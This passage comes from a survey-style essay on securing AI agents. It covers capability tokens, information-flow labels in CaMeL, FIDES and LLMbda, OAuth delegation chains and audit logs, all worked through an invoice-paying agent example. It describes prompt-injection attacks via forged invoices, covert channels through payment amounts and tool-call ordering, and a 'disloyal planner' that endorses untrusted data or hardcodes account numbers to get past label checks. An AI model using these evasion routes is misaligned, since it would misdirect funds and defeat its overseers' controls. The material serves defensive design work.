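Step 2 keeps the labels fixed. If trusted software gave the secret a different label, the monitor could block it. Relabeling would not have helped in the code-review workflow, because the ordinary task also posted data with the "embargoed vulnerability" label.

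In a separate test with 26 attacks, some designed to stay within the agent's granted authority, a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret prevented every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard let three attacks leak the secret and blocked no legitimate tasks, but a plain list of allowed destinations did just as well. Capabilities had an advantage in ten other cases. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, which the list permitted.

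The invoice agent can send information to payees through the amounts it pays. If it can pay any whole number of cents up to $5,000, it has 500,000 amounts to choose from, so each payment can carry about 19 bits, enough to send any five-digit number. A token that fixes the amount at $800 removes this channel, though the agent can still signal through the timing of the payment. Proposition 1 does not apply to this token because checking the exact amount is a check on content.

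### One over-generous grant

DelegateGuard enforces whatever grant the adapter issues, even a bad one. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and reran the 45 attacks with eleven versions of the adapter's output. With a minimal grant, none succeeded. When they added one external web address as a permitted sink, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded. The 15 that still failed were the attempts to act after cancellation.

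Most other mistakes were harmless or obvious. Extra labels, an unneeded operation or more room for delegation let no attacks through, at least in this benchmark. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked all 45 legitimate tasks, which a developer would notice within minutes. The extra sink, however, blocked none, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the error.

Defenders of capabilities can fairly reply that this experiment shows only the harm done by a bad grant, since an access list with the same extra entry would have failed too. Miller and colleagues themselves wrote that "no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs". But this reply doesn't answer Proposition 1, because the code-review agent needed its permission to comment and couldn't have done its job with any narrower choice of sink.

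Miller and colleagues also argue that capabilities help a deputy choose well. When a request carries its own authority, the context shows the deputy what that authority is for. This helps a program whose author has decided how to use the context, but it helps a language model much less, because an attacker may have written part of that context. Their argument therefore holds for limiting what an agent can access, but is weaker as an account of how the agent will choose among the things it can access.

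### A fresh token for every call

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) try to take more of that choice away from the model. Their agent starts without standing authority to use tools. Each time the model proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it. In their sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call, and requires the agent to first have permission to check the balance. The model also has to declare an intent, such as paying a bill. The paper doesn't treat this declaration as proof of good faith, since the model supplies it.

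For invoices, the most important check is where the recipient came from. AgentCap records which sources contained each value. The engine does not issue a token if an account number appears only in untrusted content, such as an email, but the payment can proceed if the user's instruction also contains the number.

This differs from Hardy's solution, in which the user hands over a capability along with the request. In AgentCap, the model names a recipient and a guard decides whether to allow it, much as with an access list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that narrow tokens are not enough when an attacker can alter the arguments of a legitimate call. Tracking the origin of data therefore provides more of the protection against forged invoices than the token does.

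AgentCap was tested on two public prompt-injection benchmarks, with 949 attacked instances in AgentDojo and 1,054 in InjecAgent. The last column shows how many percentage points the agents' task completion rate fell in runs without attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
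| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

These improvements are large and the drawbacks moderate, but each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmark attacks were not designed to defeat AgentCap. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change the agent's written reply, which a tool-call monitor doesn't check. Others altered an argument that the policy left unprotected, and the rest used a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

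The last two groups are easy mistakes to make in the policy, like DelegateGuard's extra sink. The sample banking policy checks the origin of the recipient but not of the amount. If the invoice company copied that policy, a dishonest supplier with an approved account could still inflate a bill.

AgentCap's response to suspicious behaviour could also block legitimate payments. Each refusal cuts the agent's trust score by 30%, so one refusal takes it from the default of 0.8 to 0.56. The sample policy requires at least 0.8 to send money. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes before it can pay anyone again. With these settings, a forger could halt the company's payments with one email that provoked a refusal, even if the forger couldn't steal any money.

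## Trusting the user but not the program: labels on data

AgentCap's most useful check against forged invoices was on where an account number came from. This is a form of *information-flow control*, which labels data and restricts where it may go or what it may influence. The idea is decades older than AI agents, and its military version already treated a person as trusted but not the software acting for them.

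### A text editor with a second job

Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) illustrates the problem with three users of one computer. Tom has a confidential file, which he lets Dick read but not Harry. Dick would never pass it on, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, the editor copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Every access check passes because the editor runs with Dick's rights. A program that does its normal job while secretly doing something else is called a *Trojan horse*. Harry designed his editor to leak files, unlike Hardy's compiler, which had no malicious code but was misdirected by a user.

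*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, meaning a program that someone else owns. Even if the service can't reach any other data, it can leak what it received or fail to perform as advertised. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad performance short of certifying the program. The customer can at least use the incorrect output as evidence for a claim, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The *confinement problem* is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak the customer's data.

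Lampson listed ways a service might leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file, or vary its load on the machine in a pattern that another program could observe. It could also encode data in its bill. To prevent this, he proposed letting the customer determine the bill and letting the service refuse the job, which he compared to a purchase order. He stressed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, so the customer doesn't need to read the code.

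### The rule against writing down

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the work behind the best-known rules of this kind. In Sandhu's simplified version, every subject s and object o has a label, λ(s) or λ(o), such as Unclassified or Secret. Then

s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o),  
s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The second rule, called the \*-property, forbids writing to a lower level. Suppose Tom's file is Secret, Tom and Dick have Secret clearance, and Harry has none. If Harry's editor runs at the Secret level, it can read the file but can't write a copy that Harry could open. If it runs at the Unclassified level, it can't read the file at all. The rules don't help if Harry also has Secret clearance. They also don't close *covert channels*, such as signals sent through processor load. Sandhu says these channels can carry several million bits per second if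 nobody has tried to limit them.

The rule against reading up applies to both people and programs, but the rule against writing down applies only to programs. In Sandhu's words, "Human users are trusted not to leak information." An officer with Secret clearance may log in at the Unclassified level and write an Unclassified memo, because the system's designers assume that the officer will leave the secrets out. A program running at the Secret level cannot write the memo, even if the officer tells it to.

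Sandhu considered this distinction between users and subjects fundamental. One human user can run many programs as subjects at different levels, but every subject runs on behalf of exactly one user.

This is the strongest evidence that security never divided everything neatly into inspected programs and accountable principals. Sandhu's subject has authority, but the rule against writing down doesn't depend on anyone having inspected the subject's code or on the subject fearing punishment. Premise 1 of the central argument is therefore too strong and needs an exception for rules already designed on the assumption that the requester is malicious.

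But the system still relies on trusting a person. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a malicious user with a high clearance doesn't need covert channels, because the rules let that user read the data directly. The organisation has to rely on vetting and penalties instead.

Companies want to give agents the discretion that these rules reserve for people. Suppose the invoice agent reads a confidential price agreement with one supplier and then has to answer an email from another. A clerk could reply and leave out the prices, but under the rule against writing down, the agent can't reply at all. The company could start a fresh session that has never read the agreement, much as the officer logs in at a lower level. This is safer than the officer's login in one respect, because the officer still remembers the secrets. But the reply then can't use even harmless information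 from the agreement.

The rules also cover only leaks. If an agent pays a bill the company doesn't owe, it has failed to perform as advertised, and Lampson had no general technical solution for that kind of failure.

### Labels for trust

Labels can help somewhat with false bills if they record how much the company trusts each piece of data. Sandhu credits this version to Biba, whose basic rule is that low-integrity information must not flow into high-integrity objects. The company's instructions would be labeled trusted and a supplier's email untrusted. Anything derived from both would be labeled untrusted, because a combination takes the least restrictive label that covers all its parts.

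A language model's output can depend on anything in its context, so a cautious system gives the output the label of the whole context. If payments require trusted inputs, a single untrusted email to the invoice agent blocks them all. This spread of restrictive labels is known as *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of agents and found that the loss of useful work depended heavily on how the agents were connected, how many there were and which tools each had. Some structural features had rank correlations with the loss of up to 0.96 in absolute value.

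Designers can reduce label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) does this with two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design:

1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language. It does not read untrusted data.
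2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

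Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the bill that supplier 212 sent on Monday. The planner writes a plan to fetch the email, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and pay. The forger's note about new bank details reaches only the quarantined model. The note may corrupt the amount, but it can't add a step that edits the supplier's record. If the plan takes the account number from the email instead, the number's label marks it as coming from there, and the policy can block the payment.

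The amount is harder to handle. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning it may come from an untrusted source. Honest suppliers state their amounts in emails, so this rule would block their bills too. The company would have to take the amount from a purchase order, which resembles Lampson's remedy for a bill that leaks data.

The interpreter also has to track labels correctly, which is difficult in Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features the restricted language inherits from Python prevent strong guarantees about information flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two leaks. In the first, a plan sets a public flag to "true", then changes it to "false" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals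 that the balance is high. The second leak is in the loop that retries failed plans, which runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough retries can recover all of it.

### Security and completed tasks

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the planner involved while the task runs. FIDES hides data only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner then sees a variable name and can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that they considered harmless or misjudged by the benchmark, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed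 without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks alone stopped every attack. Hiding data let the agent complete more tasks under those checks, about 8 percentage points more on average with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1. But in banking, the agent still completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without checks, which had completed nearly all of them.

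CaMeL's results also depend on its policy checks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on. With the checks on, it resisted every attack in the runs that finished. These counts come from 16 tasks repeated three times, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. Garby and colleagues also develop a rival system, but they cite a separate test on Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21.

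Garby and colleagues instead propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a *noninterference* theorem for it and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Roughly, the theorem guarantees that if two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, their public outputs have the same probabilities, except for differences in whether the runs finish. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run.

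Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, rehearses its plan on artificial data so that errors caused by real data can't taint its next attempt. Its plans can also *endorse* a value, which relabels it from untrusted to trusted. With the checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs on GPT-5.2. Removing endorsement lowered the count from 36 to 30 on Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 on MiMo-v2.5.

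Across the three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This overstates how effective the labels were, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan would never include the tool calls or file reads the attacker needed. In the remaining 423 runs, where the attack could have worked, the success rate was still about 0.5%.

### When the planner has to read the mail

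In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the text with a malicious payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this beyond the scope of information-flow control, and report that CaMeL's developers had excluded the same case from their threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a general assistant, but the invoice agent's ordinary job is to read documents and make the payments they specify.

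The invoice agent can avoid the problem if a clerk names the supplier and a purchase order gives the amount. It can't if it is told to handle whatever arrives in the mailbox, because the right plan then depends on the emails. CaMeL ran into this difficulty on a task that required following a file's instructions precisely. With policy checks off, the planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. The planner never read the file, but the attacker's text still controlled the tools, and the attack succeeded in two runs.

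FIDES offers a compromise for such tasks. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. It then sees only "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for an injected instruction. But such an answer can still have large effects. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that answers only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for external release. For the invoice agent, the one-bit answer to "Is this bill genuine?" could decide a $5,000 payment. Limiting the answer stops the forger from rewriting the plan but not from influencing the decision.

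Some outside text ought to influence the plan. Christodorescu and colleagues note that tool documentation has to change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that authenticated sources, such as signed documentation, might justify less restrictive labels. A supplier could likewise sign its invoices, which would rule out forgers who lack its key but wouldn't prevent the supplier from inflating a bill.

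Labels must also last as long as the data. *MemLineage (2026)* regards FIDES as the strongest published defence of its kind but notes that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. If the invoice agent saved a forger's note in a supplier's record on Monday, a new session on Tuesday could treat the note as trusted company data. Lampson avoided this by requiring confined programs to be memoryless, but the invoice agent needs a record of what it has already paid.

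### When the planner has its own aims

CaMeL and FIDES both protect an honest planner from bad data. Costa and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is trusted. Suppose instead that the invoice agent's planner tries to send money or information to someone outside the company.

Secrecy is the guarantee least affected by a disloyal planner. LLMbda's theorem applies to whatever plan the planner writes, so a disloyal planner can't email confidential prices to a rival supplier if the company labels the price agreement correctly and the email tool checks the label. Endorsement doesn't weaken this guarantee, because it changes only trust labels. FIDES protects secrecy less well because it tracks direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. A disloyal planner could use those choices as a code, for example by paying one supplier before another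 to signal that a price is above $100.

Payments are much less protected. If the planner can endorse data, it can mark a forger's account number as trusted. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that "nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely", although a plan's endorsements are fixed before it handles outside data and the surrounding software can restrict them. Randori lets the model make exceptions that Bell and LaPadula's approach left to a trusted person.

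An account number from an email can't reach the payment tool without endorsement, whatever plan the planner produces. But the planner could write an account number directly into the plan. *CaMeLoT* treats such values as trusted, and LLMbda by default treats unlabelled values the same way, so the label check wouldn't stop the payment. For this to happen, the planner would need to have the number already, perhaps because someone tampered with its training.

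CaMeL records each value's sources, so the company could close this gap by requiring the account number to come from the supplier database. This rule works against both a forger and a disloyal planner, as long as neither can edit the database. If the amount must also come from an open purchase order, the planner can pay only the suppliers and amounts in the company's records, though it may still pay them late or not at all.

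Nikolaou and colleagues partly address the problem of missing steps with a system that examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It can require that one step come before another, or that a step happen eventually. They tested it on seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling a security alert, including one that skipped human approval and one that never isolated the affected computer. The system caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks one call at a time, caught only one. They expected this difference because they had chosen the rules to go beyond what such checks can express. In another test, the user told the agent to skip the approval, and the system still rejected the resulting plan.

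The invoice company could use such a rule to reject any plan that pays a bill without first confirming that the goods arrived. But if a language model does the confirming, the payment still depends on the model's judgement.

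## Delegation: acting for someone without being them

Labels let a system trace an account number back to its source. A payment service also has to trace an agent's authority, because the invoice agent often works for a particular person. When the finance manager asks the agent to pay a bill, the manager delegates to it, which means lending it some of their own authority. The agent may then delegate part of that authority to a sub-agent.

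The usual way to do this is with OAuth, a family of standards that lets an application use someone's account without learning their password. The user approves the application, an authorization server issues an access token, and the application presents the token with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a way to trade one token for another and distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If A impersonates B, A receives all of B's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity, and it is clear that A is acting as B's representative.

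### Two tokens for one payment

The quickest way to give the invoice agent access is to let it use the finance manager's logged-in session. Once decoded, the token that reaches the payment service might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "scope": "payments.submit",
  "sub": "finance-manager"
}
```

The first three fields give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The scope is the kind of operation the token permits. The last field is the subject, which in OAuth means the party whose authority the token represents, not the process that makes the request.

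An agent that uses a manager's token is impersonating the manager, because nothing in the token mentions an agent. If the agent pays a forged bill, the payment service has the same evidence as if the manager had paid it. NIST reports that it has quickly become common for people to share their own credentials with agents. Jones and colleagues allow impersonation to be limited in scope, time and number of uses, but even a limited token doesn't show who is acting.

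With delegation, the token has one more field, "act", which identifies the actor:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "exp": 1796637600,
  "scope": "payments.submit",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

To get this token, the agent sends the authorization server one token representing the manager and another representing itself. If it sends only the manager's token, the result can only be impersonation. The manager's token can also include a "may_act" field, which lists who may act for the manager. Even then, Jones and colleagues let the server decide whether the new token names both parties.

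The payment service can now treat the two cases differently. It might let the manager pay up to $50,000 in person, but only $5,000 when the invoice agent is acting for the manager.

### A manager, an agent and a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent hands the payment itself to a sub-agent. The server can record this by putting one "act" field inside another:

```
"sub": "finance-manager",
"act": {
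  "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside. The payment service must base its decision only on the current actor and the token's top-level fields. Earlier actors are, in the standard's words, "informational only". So if the company suspends the invoice agent after a suspicious email, the payment service isn't supposed to refuse the sub-agent's payment because of that suspension, even though it can see the invoice agent's name in the sub-agent's token.

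Revoking the manager's original token may not help either, because the exchange doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. An implementation can pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the tokens in the standard's examples last a minute or an hour.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that an agent in the middle of such a chain may request and receive a token with a wider scope than it held itself. Tallam's alternative is the *composite principal*, which treats the whole chain as the principal:

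Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩, where πᵢ = (pᵢ, Kᵢ, tᵢ, τᵢ).

For each link, pᵢ is the party, Kᵢ is the set of permissions it holds, tᵢ is the time of the delegation, and τᵢ is how long the delegation lasts. The delegating party signs each link, so a later agent can't quietly rewrite an earlier one. The chain's effective authority is the intersection of the sets, after removing anything that has expired:

K\*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ.

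Suppose the payment sub-agent also works for the treasury department and already has wide permissions of its own.

| Party | Look up a supplier | Change bank details | Payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Yes | Yes | $50,000 |
| Invoice agent, as delegated by the manager | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| Payment sub-agent | Yes | Yes | $20,000 |
| Effective authority | Yes | No | $5,000 |

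The manager and the sub-agent can both change bank details, but the sub-agent can't do so on this job because the invoice agent between them doesn't have that permission to pass on.

Tallam also requires attenuation at every step, so each delegated set must fit inside the one before it. If every link obeys that rule, the intersection is the last set. Computing the intersection catches links that break the rule, as well as authority that outlasts its source. Suppose the manager delegates to the agent at 9:00 for one hour, and at 9:50 the agent delegates to the sub-agent, also for one hour. The second delegation is no longer than the first, but it would run until 10:50. The intersection is empty from 10:00, when the manager's delegation expires.

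Tallam argues that this prevents the confused deputy, because a deputy's authority can never exceed its caller's. That works when the person causing the problem is in the chain. At Tymshare, the intersection would have protected the billing file from the user who typed its name. It would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because the user had no right to write to the statistics file either. To avoid that, the programmer would still have had to choose the right authority for each file.

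The invoice forger is outside the delegation chain. The manager, the agent and the sub-agent are each allowed to pay a supplier $4,000, so a forged bill for that amount falls within the intersection of their permissions if the forger has got an account into the supplier records.

### What the token leaves out

Even a perfect record of the delegation chain doesn't show why anyone is acting. The manager may have said, "Pay supplier 212 for Monday's delivery," but the token only permits the sub-agent to submit payments. If the delivery never arrived and the sub-agent pays anyway, the token still permits the payment.

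Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A field stating the intent would be easy to add, but it would prove little if the agent filled it in, and it could expose private information. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, contrasts knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing the instructions they gave an agent. The instructions might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the person's employer doesn't know about, not all of which a ticket seller needs.

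Limits can also disappear when one system translates a grant into another's terms. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that authorizes the agent to send mail without specifying either. The mail service accepts the credential as genuine and would also let the agent send the summary to Bob.

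Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this translation breaks. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let ℰ(M(P)) be the effects those controls allow, α a mapping that expresses the effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ the effects the policy permits. Then the system must satisfy

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

In the example, ⟦P⟧ contains a single effect, the summary going to Alice. The left side also contains the summary going to Bob and the payroll file going to Alice. Intersecting the permissions along the chain doesn't restore the lost limits, because if every link has the permission "may send mail", the intersection has it too.

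The mail service, or another component that sees the request first, could check the recipient and content. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detail than a scope, but the detail helps only if the service enforces it. Someone also has to notice when a tool changes. Zhou and Zhang observe that a tool might begin forwarding data to an outside company while its name and arguments stay the same, and the old grant may not cover that.

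A shared budget causes a different problem, because what remains of it depends on what other agents have done. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. If the finance manager sets aside $5,000 for the afternoon's bills and the invoice agent gives two sub-agents tokens for $5,000 each, they can spend $10,000. The intersection along each chain is correct, but it doesn't account for the other chain.

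The remedy is a shared record of the budget. Before paying, a sub-agent reserves the amount it needs. The system checks the balance and makes the reservation in one indivisible step, as databases have long done, so two sub-agents can't reserve the same money. Agents complicate this scheme when a payment times out and nobody knows whether it went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, which lets the service recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead revise its plan and split a $4,000 payment into two of $2,000, which look like new requests. The system has to keep the original $4,000 reserved until somebody establishes what happened to the first payment.

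Revocation has similar limits. Cancelling the sub-agent's token stops its next payment but not one already submitted, and it can't recall information that a recipient has already read. Revocation also needs care when an agent is shared. VERA, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, revokes a single link and lets a shared agent continue as long as another independent path still authorises it. The treasury department could therefore keep using the payment sub-agent after the finance manager had withdrawn.

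### Eight requirements and four frameworks

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how much of this developers get by default. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps. They derived eight requirements under the untrusted-model assumption, which gives the attacker control of everything the model outputs, and compared them with existing standards and four popular ways of building agents.

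One of the four is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents find and use outside tools and data. In the table, "partly or no" and "no or partly" mark places where the paper's own tables are inconsistent about MCP.

| Requirement | Token Exchange | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's grant | Yes | Partly |
| Only ever narrow authority when delegating | Partly | No |
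| Tie each token to the workload that holds it | No | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly or no |
| Pass revocations on promptly | No | Partly or no |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | Partly | No or partly |
| Make decisions outside the model | No | Partly |

The other three, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are frameworks for building agents, and none of them met any of the eight requirements by default. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running attacks with a scripted agent in place of a model, and CrewAI and AutoGen by inspecting the code that executes tools. They acknowledge that none of these frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so a developer is free to add one. Their finding on LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's.

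MCP does better because its authorization rules build on OAuth. According to South, it began with no authentication. Under the July 2026 revision, each token works only at the server it was issued for, so a malicious tool server can't use it elsewhere. But the protocol doesn't require an agent to narrow its authority before handing work to another agent. South also noted in October 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as a company's customer database.

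Deployed servers often fall well short of the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% exposed tools with no authentication. It also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that combines existing techniques to meet the eight requirements:

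1. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker.
2. A signed token represents the person's original grant.
3. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the receiving workload.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting the model and logs the chain.
5. Revoking a token also revokes the tokens derived from it.

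The broker was compared with a runtime in which agents pass around one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. Four kinds of attack succeeded against that runtime: misleading an agent, replaying a stolen token, escalating privileges, and compromising a sub-agent. The broker blocked all four. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with the broad credential could take all 8,100 actions in the environment, compared with an average of 1.5 under the broker.

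The size of that reduction mostly reflects the simulation's settings. The sub-agent could do exactly what its task allowed, and the simulated tasks needed 1.5 actions on average. Dantuluri and Sundi reasonably put more weight on the fact that the sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment. The comparison is also with the worst possible arrangement, so a company that already used narrow roles would gain less.

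By design, the broker doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token if they can also present the victim's workload identity. This is awkward for sub-agents that run inside their parent's process, because they may share its identity, and the broker then can't tell them apart.

More seriously, the eight requirements don't include shared budgets. A broker could give two sub-agents a valid token each for the same single purchase and still meet all eight. The broker also treats an action as an abstract pair of a tool and a resource. Dantuluri and Sundi concede that a real system would have to map actual calls onto these pairs faithfully, the step that failed when "send this summary to Alice" became "may send mail". They have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model.

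### Standards in progress

The case for replacing impersonation is not new or especially controversial. South made it in the October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards built on OAuth. South argued that OAuth works well when an agent works synchronously inside one organisation, but falls short when agents cross organisations, work long after the user has left, or serve several people at once. If the finance manager and a junior clerk instruct the invoice agent in the same chat channel, the agent receives instructions from people with different permissions in one context. South knew of no popular protocol for that arrangement. In March 2026, a foundation group told NIST that the infrastructure was still maturing but people already expected fine-grained results from it (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

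The group was answering a NIST request for information about securing AI agents. In February, NIST had separately published a concept paper in which Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate agent identity with existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. Among other questions, they asked how to handle authority in "on behalf of" scenarios. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments and begun a blog series, whose second post was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In mid-November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's new name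 for AI.) The project's planned practice guide is therefore some way off.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published RFC 8693, writes the detailed rules for tokens. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications define no consistent way to use the "act" field across different kinds of token, or to record what type of entity the actor is. That proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and its April version had an expiry date of 1 November 2026. A separate effort, Transaction Tokens, explores ways to carry the details of an authorization along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows at each step. NIST counts it among the specifications still evolving. OAuth 2.1, on which MCP relies, is also formally a draft.

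At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, two working groups held a joint session on whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan, who reported on the meeting, illustrates why this matters with the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent. Another session covered delegation and tracing what agents do.

NIST's project will initially cover only agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. That scope includes the example of the finance manager, the invoice agent and its sub-agent. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, so the company will need other guidance if a supplier sends its own agent to ask about a late payment.

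## Audit logs: whose name goes on the record

Suppose that on Monday, 16 November 2026, the company pays a supplier's bill for $4,800 and the money goes to a stranger's account. The supplier complains a week later, and an investigator opens the payment service's log to find out who sent the money.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes a family of controls for audit logs. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces them for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. An audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. An *audit trail* is the set of records from across a system, compiled so that their times agree to within a stated tolerance. *Attribution* means linking an event to whoever was responsible for it. The control closest to this in the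 catalogue binds the identity of whoever produced a piece of information to the information itself.

*Non-repudiation* is a stronger requirement that calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. According to NIST's commentary in STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation*, this protects against senders who deny sending a message and signatories who deny signing a document. FedRAMP requires non-repudiation only for its most demanding class of systems.

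With the words in brackets, evidence about a process counts as evidence about a person. That is reasonable for most software. When a manager clicks "pay", the browser submits only that payment.

### From an account to an explanation

An auditor who finds an account name in a log usually draws two inferences:

1. This account acted, so the person who holds it acted.
2. This person acted, so this person can explain why.

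Neither inference was ever certain, since thieves steal passwords and executives lend theirs to assistants. But those were exceptions, and with agents they become the normal arrangement. The log entry for the $4,800 depends on how the company gave its agent access:

```
Agent uses the manager's session
14:02:07  payment-service  account=finance-manager
          submit $4,800 to account 7719  accepted

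Agent uses a shared service account
14:02:07  payment-service  account=finance-service
          submit $4,800 to account 7719  accepted

Agent uses its own account
14:02:07  payment-service  account=invoice-agent  for=finance-manager
          submit $4,800 to account 7719  accepted
```

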